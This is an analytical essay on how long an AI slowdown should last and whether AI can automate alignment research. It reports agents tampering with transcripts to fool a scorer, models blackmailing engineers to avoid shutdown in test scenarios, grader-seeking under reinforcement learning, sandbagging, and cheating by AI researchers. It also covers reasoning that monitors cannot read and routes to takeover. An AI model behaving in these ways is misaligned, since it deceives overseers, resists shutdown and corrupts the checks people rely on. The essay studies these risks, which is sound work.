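On the question of how much time alignment needs, the incident is most informative about whether people can correct mistakes. They corrected this one, but it took nearly eight weeks from the first signs, even though the agents were not trying very hard to hide. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tampered with transcripts to fool the scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". More capable agents trying to deceive humans might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Checking was difficult even afterwards, because the transcripts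 were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

Amodei's lesson from the incident falls between these two. He wants more time than a quick repair would need, but far less than MIRI wants. He points out that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and wants every leading developer to act as if this one had happened at its own company.

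### What researchers can fix, and what they can't yet see

Researchers can sometimes remove a fault once they know about it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down when fictional situations gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

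The researchers first tried the obvious method, which was to train a model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in situations similar to the test. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a much larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This also reduced the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

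The optimistic conclusion is that a model can learn principles and apply them in situations very unlike its training. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. If alignment training generalizes this well, developers don't have to anticipate every dangerous situation and have much less work to do.

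In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after Anthropic trained it directly on situations like those in the blackmail test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had the direct training. A company that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. In separate work on having AIs repair alignment failures, Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment and that it did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training.

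A second experiment shows why a good score can be so hard to interpret. A model that wants to do what its developers intend behaves just like one that wants to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. In one copy's documents, graders reward some feature *f*, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, while the developers want the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

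grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the developers don't) − (rate of *f* when the developers want it and the grader doesn't).

A model that follows its grader has a large positive gap, one that follows its developers has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap close to zero. The researchers measured the gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and it grew as training went on. When they set the grader against users instead of developers, the later versions again sided more with the grader. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

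Pessimists can argue from this result that if more reinforcement learning makes models more focused on the grader, the training that makes AI more capable could also make its test results less informative. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might not help, because it could teach a model which behaviour its graders now reward without changing its motives. Optimists can reply that the experiment used an older model before any safety training, so it can't show how much of the tendency survives in released models. The experiment is also progress on telling whether alignment has worked, because it gave researchers a way to measure something they could previously only suspect.

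Progress on that problem has to outpace the growth of the models, and it may be falling behind in monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI believes it could have caught the July attack by reading what its agents wrote while they reasoned. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. Lindsey's team once aimed mainly to fully understand how AI models work internally. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

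### Why present models settle so little

In nearly all of these studies, people knew what the right behaviour was, so they could see that the blackmail was wrong and the promise broken, and write training examples accordingly. A superintelligence would often do work that nobody could judge, so its graders would sometimes reward mistakes or deception without knowing it. The failures in these studies also did little harm. Kutasov and colleagues could try one set of training data after another because a Claude model that chose blackmail in a made-up story harmed no one. And if AI systems come to do most AI research, the methods used to build a superintelligence may have little in common with those that produced today's models, so remedies for today's faults may not work on it.

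Evidence of failure has the same limits. The July attack involved an experimental model with reduced safeguards and many impossible tasks. It shows that OpenAI's methods were not good enough for the models it already had, but not that better methods would fail on stronger models or that researchers would need twenty years to find them.

The experiments do give a rough idea of how quickly people can deal with a fault they know about. Anthropic published a fairly general treatment for the blackmail problem about a year after describing it. Someone who expects only a few more faults of that kind, which separate teams could work on at the same time, could arrive at an estimate like Amodei's year or two. But someone who expects the dangerous faults to be ones nobody has seen yet, in models that haven't been built, can't base an estimate on that year.

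## Is it better to slow down early, or only once models are highly capable?

If the worst faults will appear only in future models, people have a reason to save any slowdown until those models exist, but also a reason to fear that it will be too late by then. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, often hears people say that AI should pause at some point, but not yet. In *AI pause* (2026), she says their reasons for waiting are weak.

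### The case for waiting

Extra time is worth most just before the danger begins if safety researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a moratorium in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model. Belrose pointed out that people almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they watch what it does, correct it and try again. A ban on stronger models would have limited researchers to systems that Belrose thought they could already align pretty well, leaving them little to correct.

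Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to test their ideas on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and Belrose thought the results did little good and may have misled people. But a pause wouldn't recreate those conditions, because researchers would keep the models they already had. Old models can also remain useful for a long time. The 2026 experiments on blackmail and on reward-seeking both used models that stronger ones had already replaced. Still, a pause in 2023 would have ruled out the reward-seeking experiment, because it needed versions of a model from a long reinforcement learning run of a kind that companies adopted only after GPT-4.

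Others in the 2023 debate agreed that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would come too early, but wanted a commitment to stop later. Under this conditional pause, evaluators would test new models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model reached a set threshold would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that the danger wouldn't arise. One suggested test was for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. The threshold might be doing 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

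A conditional pause would give researchers better models to study. It might also last longer than an immediate one, since clearer evidence of danger should create more political will. And it would be easier to adopt because nobody would have to stop what they were already doing.

Amodei says the question for a pause in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and likened alignment work on such early models to psychology experiments on bacteria. Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff, similarly thinks almost nothing useful would have come from a pause shortly after GPT-4's release.

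Amodei's question had some good answers even in 2023. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that companies were far from able to protect dangerous models from theft, and that fixing this would not be quick. Companies could have used a pause to improve their security, and governments could have used it to start negotiations, which usually take years. Neither task requires a powerful model. So the bacteria comparison is a good argument against pausing in 2023 to do alignment experiments, but a weaker argument against any pause that year.

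A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a six-month pause in 2023 would take away about three months later on, because better chips would accumulate during the pause and speed up progress once it ended. At that rate, waiting to slow down is better if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter guessed that it is worth ten. Both numbers are hunches, but if they are anywhere near right, a pause in 2023 would have done alignment research more harm than good.

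Extra months of delay may also lose value quickly once models are highly capable. When researchers can first study a nearly dangerous model in a secure laboratory, they can run experiments that were impossible before, and the easiest discoveries might take only weeks or months. That is a reason to save some of the available delay for that point, but not necessarily all of it.

### The case for stopping early

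Stopping AI development at the last safe moment requires knowing when that moment is, and Grace argues that nobody knows this. Some current models already seem somewhat dangerous, new ones arrive quickly, and nobody can tell how dangerous each one is. Stopping would also take time, and capabilities would keep rising in the meantime, so people might build a model past the dangerous threshold before the stop takes effect.

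A model can also cross the threshold after training, as people find better ways to use it. Karnofsky worried that someone might steal a model that was safe at the time and that cheap improvements could later make it dangerous. He therefore thought that even models slightly larger than the best of 2023 would add to the risk. A rule based only on what a model can do when tested would miss this danger.

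In June 2026 the US government abruptly restricted Anthropic's most advanced models. One commenter on Grace's post took this as evidence that Washington could also stop development quickly, by ordering the big American companies to halt and working out the details later. Another described a slower path, in which advocates win over the public and officials, experts work out how to track chips, a first round of talks fails, and governments finally agree on a pause that starts two years later. The June restrictions show how fast a government can act once it has decided to, but they are weaker evidence of how long it would take to decide, or to bring in China. They also restricted only the use of existing models, and Anthropic could still develop new ones.

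The decision would probably be hardest for the companies. A company with a model close to human level would be giving up a huge and certain profit to avoid a catastrophe that might never happen. Its leaders could easily persuade themselves that the model was safe enough, or that a less careful rival would build it anyway. By then, small groups with such models might also be able to do research that once took a large team of specialists, so a pause would be harder to enforce. But if AI had begun to take many people's jobs, voters might demand a pause that they would not support today.

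Some people also doubt that alignment research needs ever stronger models. They want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than any that exist, and a method that researchers can develop only on the newest model may not work on the next one. This is a good reason to do more theory and more experiments on existing models. But researchers would still need a stronger model at some point to test whether a method works on it.

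A first pause might make a second one easier. Grace thinks many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, and that seeing one would change their minds. A first pause would also leave behind the institutions needed for another. Commenters disagreed about whether the pandemic supports this view, since governments learned to impose restrictions quickly but many people came to resent them. Davidson worries that a pause today could make a later one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. So the effect on later pauses may depend mostly on what the first one achieves, and anyone who wants an early pause should decide beforehand what it should achieve. Lifland, for example, thinks an immediate pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

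In November Grace added that stopping too late would be far worse than stopping too much. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. This argument would be strong if the only harm from an early stop were some lost progress, but it is weaker against Davidson and Belrose, who think an early stop could leave people less able to deal with the danger when it comes.

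Risks other than misaligned AI are another reason to pause early, if people are going to pause at all. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, points out that the world may become more dangerous as AI improves, because more people will be able to make biological weapons. A year's pause at a later stage might therefore carry more risk from such causes than a year's pause today.

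### Three situations, and how to tell them apart

Whether to stop early depends largely on which of three situations people are in:

- An early pause costs little. People can then stop now and stop again later, and there is no need to choose.
- An early pause is costly, but a late one is safe, because AI greatly speeds up safety research before it poses much risk.
- AI becomes seriously dangerous before it speeds up that research much. Anyone waiting for better models to help would meet the danger first.

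Some people think the evidence mostly rules out AI becoming very dangerous without also being very useful. Models have improved quickly at programming and mathematics, while their misbehaviour and their ability to sabotage work secretly seem to have grown more slowly. Misbehaviour and the ability to sabotage would both have to increase sharply for this to happen.

Others think the third possibility is the most likely. They reply that the harmlessness of current AIs is no evidence that an AI able to double the speed of the hardest alignment research would be harmless too. This seems at least partly right. Trends in today's models are some evidence about slightly better ones, but the abilities that the hardest research requires may also be what makes an AI dangerous.

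Researchers could learn more by tracking both whether models misbehave more often or more seriously as they become more capable, and whether they get better at judging which research is worth doing. If misbehaviour gets worse while research judgement stalls, the third situation becomes more likely. If research judgement improves and misbehaviour doesn't get worse, the second becomes more likely. More sophisticated misbehaviour would not be enough by itself to support the third, because a more capable model does everything in a more sophisticated way. A falling rate of misbehaviour is harder to interpret than a rising one, since a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

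To find out whether an early pause has only small drawbacks, people would have to look at evidence such as how much ground rivals gained during a short slowdown and whether public support for another one rose or fell afterwards.

The events of 2026 don't fit any of the three situations neatly. Someone who expected the third would have predicted a failure like the attack on Hugging Face. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after the attack, reports that researchers had sounded optimistic a few months earlier and no longer did. But a change in mood and one severe incident are not enough to establish a trend. The attack also nearly coincided with the research speedup that Amodei describes, but that speedup is in capabilities, and nobody has shown an equal one in alignment.

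### An illustration of the trade-off

An example with invented numbers shows how the best time to slow down depends on these questions. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 70% without a slowdown, and people can slow down only once, for 12 months, either today or after one to four more generations of models. Each month of research during the slowdown lowers the risk by one percentage point if the slowdown starts today, by two if it starts after one more generation, by three after two, and so on. But each new generation also makes it more likely that they have already passed the threshold, which in this example makes catastrophe certain.

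If *p* is the chance of overshooting and *r* is the risk that remains after the 12 months of research, then

total risk = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

| New generations before stopping | Risk left after 12 months (*r*) | Chance of overshooting (*p*) | Total risk | Total risk if overshooting is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0% | 58% | 58% |
| 1 | 46% | 2% | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 34% | 8% | 39% | 45% |
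| 3 | 22% | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 46% | 82% |

With these numbers, stopping after three generations is best, though stopping after two is almost as good. If overshooting is twice as likely, two becomes clearly better than three. Two is also best if the value of research grows half as fast with each generation. If both changes apply, the best stopping point is after one generation.

Having fewer months available for a pause also favours pausing earlier. With only six months, pausing after two generations is slightly better than pausing after three, because waiting longer adds the same danger but gains less research. This contradicts the common intuition that a short pause should be saved for the very end.

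The example assumes that each month of pausing today leaves one less month for pausing later, and Grace rejects that assumption. If people could pause for 12 months today and still pause for 12 months later, they could lower the risk by 12 points now and by another 48 after three generations, bringing the total risk down to 28%. The size of that improvement suggests that whether an early pause shortens a later one matters at least as much as exactly when to pause.

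People could also spread the slowdown out. Carlsmith thinks imagining a single pause that solves the problem is misleading, and prefers restraints that apply again at each new level of capability. Davidson suspects that, for the same total delay, slowing down is better than stopping because researchers can deal with problems as they appear. In the example, spending three months at each of the first four stopping points lowers the risk by only 30 points, because half of those months come early, when each month of research lowers it less. If the repeated checks removed all danger of overshooting, the total risk would be 40%. That is slightly worse than the best single stop in the original version, but better than the 45% that a single stop achieves when overshooting is twice as likely. Repeated checks are most useful when people can't otherwise tell that they are approaching the threshold.

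Real checks would be imperfect, and the example leaves out a great deal, including the research people do while they wait and any chance of surviving an overshoot.

### Have the models of late 2026 met the conditions of 2023?

Models are now good enough to study. Belrose's argument about research quality relied on GPT-4 being about as well aligned as anyone could expect, and hardly anyone would say that of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei now has an answer to his own question, which is to do alignment work on current models and hold a public debate about how society should use AI. A pause today would still keep researchers from studying next year's models, but they would have plenty of work to do on current ones.

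The condition for a conditional pause, that models had become dangerous, may also have been met. The July attack showed the sort of ability the test was meant to catch early. However, hacking is different from self-replication, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards. If regulators had adopted the rule in 2023, they would at least have had to decide in July whether to pause.

The journalist Kelsey Piper set a much later condition in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023). She thought it most important to stop when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. In June, people at Anthropic were still choosing which problems to work on, so that moment had probably not come. But Piper also wanted to start slowing down in 2023 and to slow down more later, so she was not arguing for going at full speed until that moment.

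Amodei and Lifland both think the time to slow down has come, so their disagreement about whether to pause can't be about whether models are capable enough to be worth studying. Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and Lifland would go as slowly as possible without losing to China even if talks on a deal failed.

Some people may still want to delay a slowdown because researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's. That was also true in 2023 and will probably be true next year, so by itself this argument would always favor waiting. Anyone who relies on it needs to name in advance the ability or incident that would be enough to justify slowing down, as supporters of conditional pauses tried to do.

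## How much of the alignment work could AI do, and does that favour stopping at human-level AI?

One reason to save a slowdown for later is that researchers would have better models to study. Another is that capable models could do the research themselves. If AIs can do most of the alignment work, the best time to slow down may be when they first become able to do it.

### The case for stopping at human level

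Good alignment researchers are scarce, and training new ones takes years. Once an AI can do their job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each may work much faster than a person. If people stop AI development before that point, they do without this labour, but if they continue at full speed after it, they have little time to use the labour, because the same AIs also speed up the research that leads to superintelligence. To get both the labour and the time, people would have to stop after AI can do alignment research but before it becomes superintelligent.

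Suppose the remaining alignment work would take people 20 years, human-level AIs would make it ten times as fast, and superintelligence would arrive one year after human-level AI if nobody paused. If people paused before human level until alignment was solved, they would wait 20 years. If they never paused, researchers would get through ten years' worth of work, half of what's needed, before superintelligence arrived. Pausing at human level for one extra year would give them time to finish.

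A forum post, *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. Its author would let AI advance until it makes AI researchers about ten times as productive, then hold it at that level for at least a year, preferably two or three. The author argues that research by people alone gradually slows because each advance leaves newcomers with more to learn before they can contribute. The author expects AI-assisted research to run out of easy progress too, but much sooner, and so thinks ten years at this level would be longer than necessary.

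Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) calls the right place to stop a "sweet spot", the range of capability in which AIs can greatly improve safety but can't take over, given the precautions people have in place. If people can get only a limited delay, there is a good case for using it here, because earlier AIs would help less and later ones could overpower everyone. But Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists. An AI that can transform safety research might already be able to take over, or capabilities might rise through the range too quickly for anyone to benefit. Better precautions would widen the range, and AIs could help develop them.

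### How Plan A would use the pause

Plan A would stop AI development at the top of the human range. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan, described its alignment work in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first stage is to contain the AIs well enough to use them safely even if they are misaligned.

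Kokotajlo expects they will be, though with faults such as occasional dishonesty rather than thorough malice. In the second stage, researchers try to remove these faults by ordinary science. They change the training, see how the AI changes, and study what goes on inside it. They can also redesign it so that its reasoning is easier to follow. Some of the work is mundane. Companies probably still train models on some programming tasks that nobody can do honestly, which rewards cheating, and cleaning up the data isn't their highest priority while they are racing. Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years and a huge investment could produce AIs that are honest and cooperative, as far as anyone can test, though nobody could be sure they would stay honest in completely new situations.

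In the third stage, enormous numbers of these AIs do alignment research, totalling tens of billions of researcher-years in Astral Codex Ten's scenario. In the fourth, people use the results to build systems that deserve more trust. Ideally, they could prove how such a system will behave, or at least rely on each trusted generation to design a better one. People also hand over authority in steps. Once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over things like launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. They require even stronger evidence before building a superintelligence.

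The plan only requires people to get enough useful work out of the first AIs, with safeguards in place, to produce AIs that they can trust with more. It is less circular than it sounds, because people don't have to trust the first AIs to solve alignment.

Kokotajlo's hopes for a ten-year slowdown depend heavily on AIs doing alignment research. He thinks a decade of research by people alone probably wouldn't be enough, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. He scorns the idea that they could do it in three months. Misaligned AIs might hide their faults until it was too late to fix them, and researchers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design.

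Safety can also slow progress by ruling out shortcuts. Kokotajlo gives the example of AIs that reason in a private internal code instead of in words. If this were five times as efficient but made the AIs impossible to monitor, developers would have to give up the gain.

If the research fails, governments can extend the pause. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. He understands MIRI's researchers to expect the plan to fail before the AI workforce starts, because the people in charge will approve AIs that only seem aligned. If so, the third stage would put a vast number of untrustworthy AIs to work on alignment.

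### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the period around human-level AI as a race between two feedback loops. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AIs that people can use safely help them make the next ones safe, judge how dangerous those are, and hold back development when necessary. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

AI may speed up safety research less than it speeds up capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can often try a change, see whether a score goes up and train AIs on that score, but much of alignment has no score that anyone trusts. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix whatever slows capabilities research down. Carlsmith worries that AIs will gain the skills needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate capabilities research. Progress in capabilities also feeds on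 itself, because a more capable AI is usually better at capabilities research. Progress in safety may not, because a safer AI isn't necessarily any better at safety research.

The size of this disadvantage makes a large difference to how long people should stop. If alignment needs *W* years of work at the human pace, AI makes that work *a* times as fast, and superintelligence would otherwise arrive *T* years after human-level AI, then

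extra time needed = *W*/*a* − *T*.

In the earlier example, *W* was 20, *a* was 10 and *T* was 1, so people needed one extra year. If AI only doubles the speed of alignment research, they need nine extra years. So two people could agree exactly on how hard alignment is, yet one could want something like Amodei's year or two and the other something like Plan A.

Some danger would remain even if the safety loop were as strong as the capabilities loop. Suppose AI-run safety research goes badly wrong in 10% of cases while capabilities research continues, and the reverse happens in another 10%. People get more time in the cases where capabilities research fails, but that doesn't help in the cases where safety research fails.

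Carlsmith takes the imbalance as a reason to work harder on automating safety research, since people working without AI would fall even further behind. He also thinks doing this work frantically during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, so he still wants capabilities to advance more slowly.

### Can people get good alignment research out of AIs?

One worry is that AIs will produce flawed research that looks right. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks the risk depends on the kind of research. He is fairly optimistic about automating work that has a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text, and work like biology or physics, where people can usually settle an argument with another experiment. The hard kind is what he calls conceptual research, such as working out whether a safety plan has missed a danger that nobody can test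 for. People can only think and argue about such questions, and alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first. AIs could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking research, such as splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, and on tools for seeing what an AI is really doing. People would use the best of these methods and tools to check the conceptual work. Carlsmith points out that the AIs need only match top human experts at this stage, so nobody has to judge superhuman research.

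This seems a good way to start, but somebody still has to decide whether a checking method that works on experimental questions also works on conceptual ones, and that is partly a conceptual question. The work may also be hard to judge even if the AI is only as capable as human experts. People usually have some reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may not have one for an AI.

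A misaligned AI might also do bad work on purpose, by planting errors or by holding back its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this only in safety research, so good work in other fields wouldn't rule it out. Carlsmith replies that the first AIs able to do safety research may not have long-term aims of their own, particularly if people give them narrow tasks. If they do have such aims, he thinks people could still use them for a while on work that can be checked very thoroughly, and use the results to build AIs without those aims, though he admits that this option should scare people.

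When he wrote that, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were plotting to gain power. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that they were, since the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. But AIs that put so much effort into fooling a scorer could do a lot of damage to alignment research even without plotting to gain power, because automated scorers would have to judge much of that research.

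Adding AIs, like adding people, also does little to speed up steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose a line of research would take people ten years, eight thinking and two waiting for models to train. AIs that think 100 times as fast would cut the eight years to about a month, but the two years of training would remain, however many AIs there were. The AIs might shorten the training time by choosing experiments well or using smaller models. People would also need time to understand the results. These delays are a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a 60-to-90-day wait will be enough, but a much smaller one for Plan A, which allows years.

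Some people doubt that alignment needs more of the kind of labour AI provides. AIs are best at well-defined tasks, and the field may be stuck because nobody has defined the right ones. Carlsmith answers that much of current alignment research is experimental, and that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research they could test. Deep new ideas can be testable too, as relativity was. The comparison is weakest for faults that appear only once an AI is able to take over, because engineers could try again after a rocket exploded.

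### Direct tests on alignment problems

Two experiments at Anthropic have put AIs to work on alignment itself. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set Claude the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

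performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score).

A method scores 0 if it leaves the student no better than its teacher, and 1 if it works as well as having the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies did much better when people gave each one a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

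The winning method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems, though another of Claude's methods failed on the coding problems. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's real training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also think Claude's ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data it worked with.

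Claude also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, for example, it noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one, so it didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that AIs can already do alignment research when success can be scored reliably, and that the main difficulty is now designing the scores. This is good news about the supply of labour, but it also supports people who say that labour isn't the main thing missing.

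In the second experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, in other models. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run.

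The part most relevant to Plan A is a test in which a weaker AI worked on aligning a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, using only about 2,000 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score; the version Anthropic released had closed 72%. So, at least by current tests, an AI can already do much of the routine work of aligning a more capable successor.

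It did so mostly by refining what people had already published. In the experiment on the ten failures, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for flattery used the same known technique. That may be enough for known faults, but faults that nobody has described would need more originality. Anthropic also had a second AI look for cheating, and it found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. At that rate, if a billion AIs produced one transcript each, 24 million transcripts would contain attempts to cheat. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because such attempts still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

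### How much research AI does in late 2026

Most other measurements cover AI research in general, much of which aims to make models more capable. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who leads the work rather than how much faster the work goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

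Outsiders have struggled to measure the speedup too. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher can do. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's research as a whole could have sped up by less than a factor of two, because it also depends on chips and on experiments that take just as long however quickly someone writes the code.

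Asking researchers how much AI helps them leaves open how much alignment work AI could do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with the sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. This matters for a plan to stop at human level because people might have to slow down before any AI could replace a human researcher.

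Alignment researchers train models and write code too, so they should benefit from much of this speedup, but they also have to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement at difficult points in real research sessions, comparing Claude's next step with the one a human researcher chose. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If this continues, AIs could soon take over many of the small decisions in an alignment experiment. The result is weaker evidence that they could choose a better direction for the whole field.

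### Where to stop if AI's skills arrive unevenly

Claude's successes in alignment research so far have come on problems where a score measures progress. AIs may therefore be able to run experiments and write code long before they can tell whether a safety argument is sound. People who want to stop at human-level AI would then have to decide which human abilities they mean.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes that accompany Plan A, proposes stopping at the lowest level of general ability that would let AIs take over both AI research and safety work, after some extra training for the safety work. If safety work requires conceptual research and AIs are unusually bad at it, they will reach that level late. By then they might speed up capabilities research enormously, which would make it much harder to stay at that level.

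The notes advise a company 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, rather than governments with a treaty. The company would spend most of its lead at human-level AI before letting AIs manage their own development. It would usually gain nothing from more capable AIs, because people couldn't check their work any faster. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. If the company might be unable to contain human-level AIs, it could stop sooner, but the notes suggest it would probably do better to accept some risk of losing control on the way and keep more time to prepare the handover. A company with a large lead could pause earlier and still have enough time at human level. Slowing down early would also lose it little of its lead if its main rivals were advancing mostly by stealing its work.

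Even with all this, the notes call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", because a company with such a short lead can't make the process very safe. So someone can accept the whole case for stopping at human level and still think that stopping there for a few months probably wouldn't prevent disaster.

People might also stop more than once. Carlsmith suggests that AIs may be able to help with coordination, for instance by designing better ways to verify an agreement, before they can do much alignment research. A first stop at that level could make a longer one possible later.

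People who think AI can't safely help with alignment at all have reason to stop before AI reaches human level. Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders, at least as of early 2024, didn't think people could solve alignment at their current level of intelligence either. They wanted to halt AI and find ways to make human researchers smarter, for example by copying human minds onto computers. This view also favours a longer stop, because those smarter researchers don't exist yet. The Plan A notes give a guess, with very low confidence, of three to five years for copying minds, but this assumes a huge amount of help from powerful AIs.

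## How long should a slowdown last if nobody knows how hard alignment is?

Nobody knows how much safer a year of research would make a superintelligence, whether people or AIs do the work. A simple model shows how the best length for a slowdown depends on this rate, and how much people lose by having to choose without knowing the rate.

### A minimal model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose people could launch a superintelligence today, with a chance *r* of catastrophe. If they wait, safety research lowers that risk at a rate of *k* a year, so after *t* years it is *r*·exp(−*kt*). But each year of waiting also brings a chance *h* of some unrelated catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. For a good outcome, people have to get through the wait and then launch safely:

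chance of a good outcome = exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*·exp(−*kt*)).

Another year is worth waiting as long as it removes more danger than it adds. That stops being true once the risk at launch has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *k*), so the best wait is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*r*(*h* + *k*)/*h*),

or zero if this is negative.

A small *k* means that alignment is hard and a year of work achieves little. In every row of the table, the risk at launch starts at 50%, so launching immediately would give a 50% chance of a good outcome.

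| *k* | Yearly fall in the risk at launch | Background danger per year (*h*) | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2% | 3.2 years | 92% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2% | 11 years | 67% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 2% | none | 50% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.2% | 85 years | 77% |

When alignment is easy, as in the first row, research removes nearly all the danger within about three years, so waiting longer gains little. In the second row, progress is slow enough that the risk is still worth reducing after a decade. In the third, a year of research lowers the risk at launch by about one percentage point, but the year's background danger adds about as much risk, so people gain nothing by waiting. As alignment gets harder, the best wait therefore gets longer at first and then shorter. With these values of *r* and *h*, the best wait is never longer than 12 years, and it peaks when research lowers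 the risk by 6% or 7% a year.

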